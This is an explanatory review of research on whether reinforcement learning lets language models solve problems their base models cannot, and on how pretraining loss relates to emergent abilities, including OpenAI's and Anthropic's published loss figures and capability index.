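All 20 starting models had already been through post-training that taught them to reason at length, so they had already made much of the gain that a true base model might make. The main physics set can also show only limited reach, because Yang had kept only problems that another model, with 8 billion weights, solved at least sometimes. But on the 671 unfiltered problems, reach was still only between −0.6 and 1.8 points.

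The definition of "unsolved" matters more. If a starting model gets seven answers wrong and runs out of tokens on the eighth, the problem doesn't count towards reach, even if the trained model solves it every time. Problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes left unfinished accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most pairs and a third in those where the token limit was tight. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of these problems that the trained models had solved. If all these problems counted as unsolved, reach would rise above 2 points only for ProRL v2, where it would be 6.7 points.

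Yang also tried to teach an 8-billion-weight model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved, using help such as hints or a teacher's solution. After 60 updates of reinforcement learning, this help had produced no clear benefit on new problems over the same training without it. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28% but didn't improve its results on others. The experiment was too small to show what longer training would do.

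### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues started from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, which avoids one weakness of Yang's comparison. Their experiment intervenes while the base model writes, like the experiments that steer a base model into reasoning. At each position, a program compares the base model's most likely next token with the trained model's. If the two match, the base model samples as usual. If they differ, the program inserts the trained model's token.

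On the AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain, although the program inserted only about 4% of the tokens. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright". When the base model was forced to start with that word, that change alone raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain.

The later insertions added another 5.2 points. Inserting the base model's own most likely token at such positions added only 1.5, so less random sampling can't explain the whole gain. Imitating the trained model's habits doesn't explain it either. The trained model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it at positions chosen by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%. Words like "Alright" and "Wait" made up less than 3% of the inserted tokens in a sample of successful answers,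 while three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

The trained model contributed more than "about 4%" suggests. The combined answers averaged 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens per answer, and each choice affected what the base model wrote next. As with steering, the result doesn't show what the base model could do on its own.

It does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause the loss at large k. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The advantage over the base model could be due to chance, but the advantage over the trained model probably isn't. The trained model's decisions seem to help on more problems than it solves by itself.

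### Problems solved only after reinforcement learning

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning does enable models to solve new problems. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to much longer training. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reported increase in solvable problems was largest where the starting model was weak.

Yang's tests of ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps, give this claim some support. The model had two of the five wins that passed Yang's checks, and it had the largest reach of the 20 models if unfinished problems count as unsolved. But its whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing more problems. Longer training also didn't generally go with greater reach, with a correlation of only 0.13 across the 16 models that have a published number of steps.

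Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Suppose f reverses a word and g doubles every letter. A model that can do each may still fail to do one after the other, and learning to chain them would give it a new skill. The experiments with invented algebraic systems found such an effect, though whether to call it a new capability is disputed.

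#### Choosing problems near the limit

Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning in rounds. At the start of each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to measure what the current model could do. They then picked ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it didn't solve at all, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to them. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to a range of problems chosen to include hard ones, but not too many on which every attempt would fail, because the model would learn nothing from those.

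After three rounds, pass@256 on AIME and MATH500 had risen by an average of 9.8 points over the five original models. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had failed in all 256 attempts. Chance must explain some of these, but it can't explain most of the gain, because the figures imply that only 38 problems went from solved to unsolved.

The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone expands what a model can solve, because the stronger model's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 20% of MATH500 at the first attempt in Cai and colleagues' tests, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. A tighter token limit or stricter marking could cause such a gap. If so, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answers or format them correctly.

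#### Writing specifications for programs

The largest difference at high k comes from a task where guessing helps little. Wang and colleagues trained models to read a programming problem and write a specification for it in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For a sorting program, the specification must state that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. An answer passes only if it compiles, agrees with test cases and is accepted by several language-model judges.

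They fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on 19,500 examples of this and related tasks, then applied reinforcement learning. On 300 test problems, pass@1 went from 4.5% in the original model to 18.7% after fine-tuning and 65.7% after reinforcement learning. They then gave the last two models 256 attempts at each problem.

| Result within 256 attempts | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 256 |
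| Only the model after reinforcement learning solved it | 33 |
| Only the fine-tuned model solved it | 1 |
| Neither solved it | 10 |

In all, the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% and the trained one 96.3%. The fine-tuned model was still improving, but each doubling of the number of attempts added less, and the last added only 2.7 points.

Two features of the training may explain the contrast with the mathematics results, because they gave the model much more to learn from than whether its final answer was right. First, the reward gave partial credit, for example 0.1 for an answer that didn't compile and 0.2 for one that compiled but failed its tests. No attempt passed in 37% of the groups of attempts at specifications, but 88% of those groups still contained different rewards, so the model could learn from them. Second, 40% of each batch consisted of repair tasks, in which the model received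 a failed attempt with compiler messages or a judge's comments.

Some of the 33 wins may be marking errors, since the team found errors in ten of the 100 accepted specifications it reviewed. But reinforcement learning also raised pass@1 from 57.3% to 91.9% on a separate benchmark that compares answers with reference specifications, so the model hadn't merely learned to satisfy the judges.

### Why the results differ

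One likely reason is how familiar the task is. Pretraining corpora contain a lot of school and competition mathematics but few formal specifications in Lean, so a model has more left to learn about specifications. Similarly, in the experiments with arithmetic word problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems longer than those used in pretraining, but not on familiar ones. However, part of what a model learns on an unfamiliar task may be basic. During Wang and colleagues' training, the share of attempts that failed to compile fell from 49% to 16%. This could reasonably count as learning a format, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis.

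The strength of the starting model also affects how much training can add. Yang's starting models were right on 85% to 91% of the MATH-500 answers they finished within 16,000 tokens, which left few more problems that training could teach them to solve. A weaker model has more room to improve, but it may succeed too rarely to learn from a simple right-or-wrong reward. Partial credit reduces this problem. Wang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-weight model whose first 1,200 attempts at writing a specification all failed to compile. Fine-tuning brought its pass@1 to 1.2%, and 80 steps of reinforcement learning raised that to 13.7%.

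The evidence on training length and on help with hard problems is mixed. ProRL v2 stands out among Yang's models, but it differs from the others in token limit, data and algorithm as well as training length. Two of the 20 models, QuestA and KnowRL, were trained with partial solutions or hints in the prompts. They had the greatest reach on the harder physics set, but it was at most 1.8 points. The two models also shared some training problems, so the choice of problems might explain the result as well as the hints do.

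Any two of these studies differ in more than one of these respects. For example, Wang and colleagues used a less familiar task than Yang's, a starting model that was weaker at its task, and a more informative reward. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train the same base model on a familiar and an unfamiliar task, with and without partial credit, and measure pass@k at several points in a long run.

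### What sampling can't settle

No finite number of failures can show that a base model can't solve a problem, since softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. A run of 256 failures is compatible with a true success rate of 1.2%, and one correct answer in 256 could be a guess. A claim that reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve problems its base model can't therefore has to include the number of attempts, the token budget and the sampling method.

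It is more useful to measure how many attempts the base model needs to match the trained one. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues' smaller base model never needed more than four times as many. Its pass@4 was 20.8%, against the trained model's pass@1 of 19.8%, and the ratio fell as k rose. For specifications in Lean, the fine-tuned model's pass@256 was below the trained model's pass@8, so it needed more than 32 times as many attempts. A developer with an automatic checker could make up for the fourfold difference by sampling more, but even that difference is a real gain in ability for someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer.

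## Pretraining loss and emergent capabilities across model generations

Measuring what a better base model contributes requires comparing different base models, not just one base model before and after further training. Researchers therefore order many base models from weak to strong and look for the point at which each ability appears. If each ability always appeared at the same point in pretraining, whatever training followed, pretraining would largely determine what a model can do.

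### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) brought the subject to wide attention. It defines an emergent ability as one that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on simple arithmetic stayed near zero through several sizes, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion weights. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, did.

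*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose five models of increasing size do multiplications with ten-digit answers, and each digit is right or wrong independently of the others. The last column of the table shows their scores when only a perfect answer gets credit.

| Model | Single digits right | Whole answers right |
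|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy on single digits rises by ten points from each model to the next, but the score for fully correct answers rises by only half a point from A to B and by 24 points from D to E. On a test of 100 problems, model A would have a 91% chance of getting none right, and so would seem to have no ability.

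When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how many characters of each answer were wrong, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. With many more test questions, even the small models got exact answers at a rate above chance. The researchers also surveyed BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and found that over 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option most probable.

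A jump in the score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. The jump can still matter to users, because the answer to a multiplication problem is wrong if even one digit is wrong. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring method explained the jumps. They thought this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice.

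### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Wei and colleagues mostly compared models by the number of weights or the amount of training computation. Neither reliably shows how well a model has learned its corpus, because a small model trained on a lot of text can predict better than a large one trained briefly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead. They trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion weights, using the same corpus, tokenizer and basic architecture.

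Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores on twelve tests, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On some tests, scores rose gradually as the loss fell. On others, including school arithmetic and a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, when scores began to rise.

This threshold remained when Du and colleagues used a smoother scoring rule, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. If it gives the right option 30%, one wrong option 34% and the others 18% each, its answer is still wrong under ordinary marking, but its Brier score improves to 0.67. Gradual progress before the threshold should have shown up this way, but none did. The choice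 of scoring rule therefore explains many jumps, but probably not these. However, the models may have crossed a threshold in handling multiple-choice questions rather than in knowledge of the subjects, since a model that can't handle the format will score at chance level whatever knowledge it has.

One skill can also change a lot while the loss changes little, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose 1% of tokens depend on arithmetic and a model's loss on them falls from 2.0 to 0.5. The typical probability it gives the right token in those cases rises from 14% to 61%, but its overall loss falls by only 0.015.

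### Fine-tuning moves the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer can use only models that still lack an ability to predict that it is about to emerge. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they fine-tuned such models on the task, varying the number of examples. After fine-tuning, weaker models performed above chance, and with more examples, even weaker models did.

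The shift was regular enough to fit with a curve. For any amount of fine-tuning data, the score stays at chance up to some level of pretraining and then climbs, and that level depends on the number of fine-tuning examples. Snell and colleagues extended the curve to almost no fine-tuning data to estimate how much pretraining a model would need to show the ability with only a few examples in its prompt. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation as the ones they had used. That range is useful for planning the next training run, but many generations of models differ by more than a factor of four.

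The point at which an ability emerges therefore depends on both the base model and what is done to it afterwards. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 applies to models prompted with a few examples, and the same models might have passed the same tests at a higher loss after some fine-tuning. Pretraining still matters, because a weaker base model needs more fine-tuning examples. The results don't show whether fine-tuning brought out an ability that was partly there or taught the missing part. In either case, a developer who tests only with prompts will underestimate what someone else could get from the model with fine-tuning.

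### OpenAI's record of its own models

The largest models in the published experiments are far smaller than the leading commercial models. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, with an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argues that pretraining creates latent capabilities, which a model has but doesn't yet reliably show, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then elicit them. The table lists the abilities he associates with each level of loss. The middle column converts the loss to perplexity.

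| Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Resolving open problems in mathematics |

Small differences in loss add up over a passage. A model whose loss is 0.15 lower per token than another's assigns a 100-token passage a probability e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as high.

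GPT-4 is the best support for Pachocki's view. He writes that it could already use written-out reasoning well, and that seeing this prompted OpenAI to train for that skill, which led to its reasoning models.

The rest of the table is weaker evidence, because the models differed in more than their loss. Post-training helped make GPT-3.5 fluent in conversation, and OpenAI's post-training was several years more advanced by the time its models were resolving open problems. The newsletter thezvi points out that loss and ability would be correlated even without a causal link if everything at a laboratory kept improving over time. Pachocki also concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't say what they will be, so his prediction would be hard to disprove.

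#### Pachocki's caveats

The most important caveat to his argument is that written-out reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its pretraining loss. He also accepts that the loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that laboratories use different test data and training mixtures.

Some of any text is unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, but nobody knows its value. If it were 0.6 on OpenAI's test data, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be 0.31 above it, and a model with a loss of 0.76 would be 0.16 above it, about half as far. If it were 0.7, the gaps would be 0.21 and 0.06, so the same fall in loss would close about 70% of the gap instead of about half.

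The test data are OpenAI's internal code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes an OpenAI developer who calls the code a very good test set because it isn't publicly available, so a model can't do well by memorising it. But adding more code to the training corpus could lower this loss without improving the model at anything else. Pachocki himself says that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on.

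### Equal loss and unequal ability

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that included the company's losses. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he objects that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which can change a model's abilities a great deal. To show how much, he compared the losses with an index that combines many tests.

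#### How the index works

The index is Anthropic's version of one developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which makes it possible to compare models that have taken different tests. Each model has a capability C, each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, and a computer chooses the values that best fit

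expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 22 points above that difficulty should score 90%. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

#### The comparison

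The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. "3.6" is the informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
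| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

IT之家, another Chinese news site, reports the same values, with the Sonnet scores rounded. One company's losses can't be compared with the other's, because the two companies measured their models on different text.

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o at practically the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Ranking these models by pretraining loss would therefore put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, the strongest of them.

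These gaps are probably too wide to be errors in the index. In the index's public version, Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2, with a range of about 121 to 130. If Anthropic's scores are about as uncertain, the 2.9-point gap between the first two Sonnets may mean little, but a 22-point gap would be hard to explain by chance.

Kaplan's result is consistent with that of Du and colleagues, who compared base models built in the same way and found that models with equal loss had equal ability. Kaplan compared finished models and found that this no longer holds when their post-training differs.

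#### Where loss still predicts ability

Pretraining made a difference in the same set of models. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher, and neither model reasons at length before answering. Loss and score are more closely related among the seven Claude models of 2026 for which 机器之心 gives both figures. These range from Fable 5, with a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, to an unreleased November model with a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. Only one pair breaks the pattern of lower loss with a higher score, and the correlation between the two is −0.95. Anthropic was presumably also improving its post-training during those months, so lower loss may account for only part of the rise in scores.

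Loss also seems to be a better guide to a model's ability than training computation. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, some far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now contribute more to ability than bigger training runs do.

However, the relation between loss and ability has not been steady. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, so it now fell as much in about seven weeks as it previously had in a year. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the public capability index.

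A developer can also change the loss without changing the finished model much. Kaplan's examples, according to 机器之心, include decaying the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining and adding a training objective. The small experiments with weight decay and learning rates support his point, since several models with a worse pretraining loss did better after fine-tuning. He therefore proposes to pace AI development by combining loss tracking with tests of finished models, outside evaluators and limits on using new models for AI research. Pachocki had proposed common limits, based on loss and other measures, that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better.

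### What else differs between these models

#### Thinking time

Unlike the reasoning models, GPT-4o usually starts its answer straight away, so part of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 comes from the extra computation o1 uses on each question. Giving GPT-4o the same number of tokens, for example by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, would show how large that part is. The effects of extra computation and reinforcement learning are hard to separate completely, because reinforcement learning also trains the model to use long reasoning well.

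Thinking time explains less of the 6.5-point gain from o1 to o3, since both models reason at length, although o3 may do so for longer. Claude 3.7 was the first Sonnet that could reason at length before answering, so thinking time may also explain part of its 7.6-point gain over Claude 3.6, as with the gain from GPT-4o to o1. Thinking time does not explain the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6, but that gain may be within the error of the index.

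According to 机器之心, Anthropic also used different test settings, running Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one. That makes comparisons between the companies unreliable, but it shouldn't affect comparisons within one company as much.

#### Mid-training

Kaplan attributes the rise at equal loss to reinforcement learning, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits it with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Mid-training may also explain some of the gain, since it greatly improved the smaller Olmo 3 model's mathematics before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss figure would not reflect such a stage if it was measured beforehand, and even if it was measured afterwards, a test on internal code might barely reflect what a model had learned from worked mathematics.

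OpenAI's model documentation lists a knowledge cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4o and o1 but June 2024 for o3, which is some reason to suspect that o3's training data was different. GPT-4o and o1 could share a base model, while o3 must have learned from newer text at some stage. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is therefore the better test of post-training, although a shared cutoff and an equal loss don't prove that the base model was the same.

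#### Tokenizers

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token gives a total of 910 for the file. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token gives a total of 859, which is almost 6% lower, although the loss per token is less than 1% lower. Some of the apparent standstill in OpenAI's pretraining after GPT-4 might therefore come from the change in tokenizer.

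The change doesn't affect Kaplan's main comparison, because OpenAI's public software library assigns the same tokenizer to GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. Even loss figures from different companies can be compared when the tokenizer and test text are the same. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

#### Self-reported figures

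Each company measured its own losses on private text, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements without permission. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The newsletter's author doubts that it is.

Both companies also used their figures to argue for a policy. OpenAI published its losses before Kaplan replied, so he couldn't have chosen them to suit his case. But the index is Anthropic's, and it relies heavily on tests that nobody outside the company can inspect. An independent comparison would use public tests and give every model the same number of tokens per question.

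### Whether reinforcement learning created the gain

Even with these confounds, pretraining loss does not determine what a finished model can do. The published loss didn't reflect the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, whether longer thinking, mid-training or reinforcement learning produced it.

The timing of progress at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that reinforcement learning played a large part. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that both companies' scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations but took effect later at Anthropic. This explanation fits OpenAI well, because its pretraining loss barely moved between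 GPT-4o and o3. It fits Anthropic less well, because its loss dropped from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, so better pretraining could explain part of its acceleration.

Even if reinforcement learning produced the whole gain, Pachocki could say that it elicited abilities latent in the base model. Kaplan's figures are compatible with that, because they describe finished models, not what the base models could do with more attempts or a little fine-tuning. Repeated sampling could help answer the question, despite its problems with lucky guesses, and so could Snell and colleagues' method. Someone with access to GPT-4o's base model could fine-tune copies of it on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 worked solutions and see how quickly they approached o1. A steep rise after 100 examples would favour elicitation, while a slow climb through all 10,000 would suggest that the model was still learning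 something.

The claim that a capability is latent also needs a limit on how much later training may contribute. Otherwise, any success of reinforcement learning could be taken as proof that the ability was already there. To be testable, the claim should name the ability, the loss at which a base model should have it, and the most further training that still counts as elicitation. OpenAI's forecast for losses between 0.70 and 0.68 specifies only the loss.
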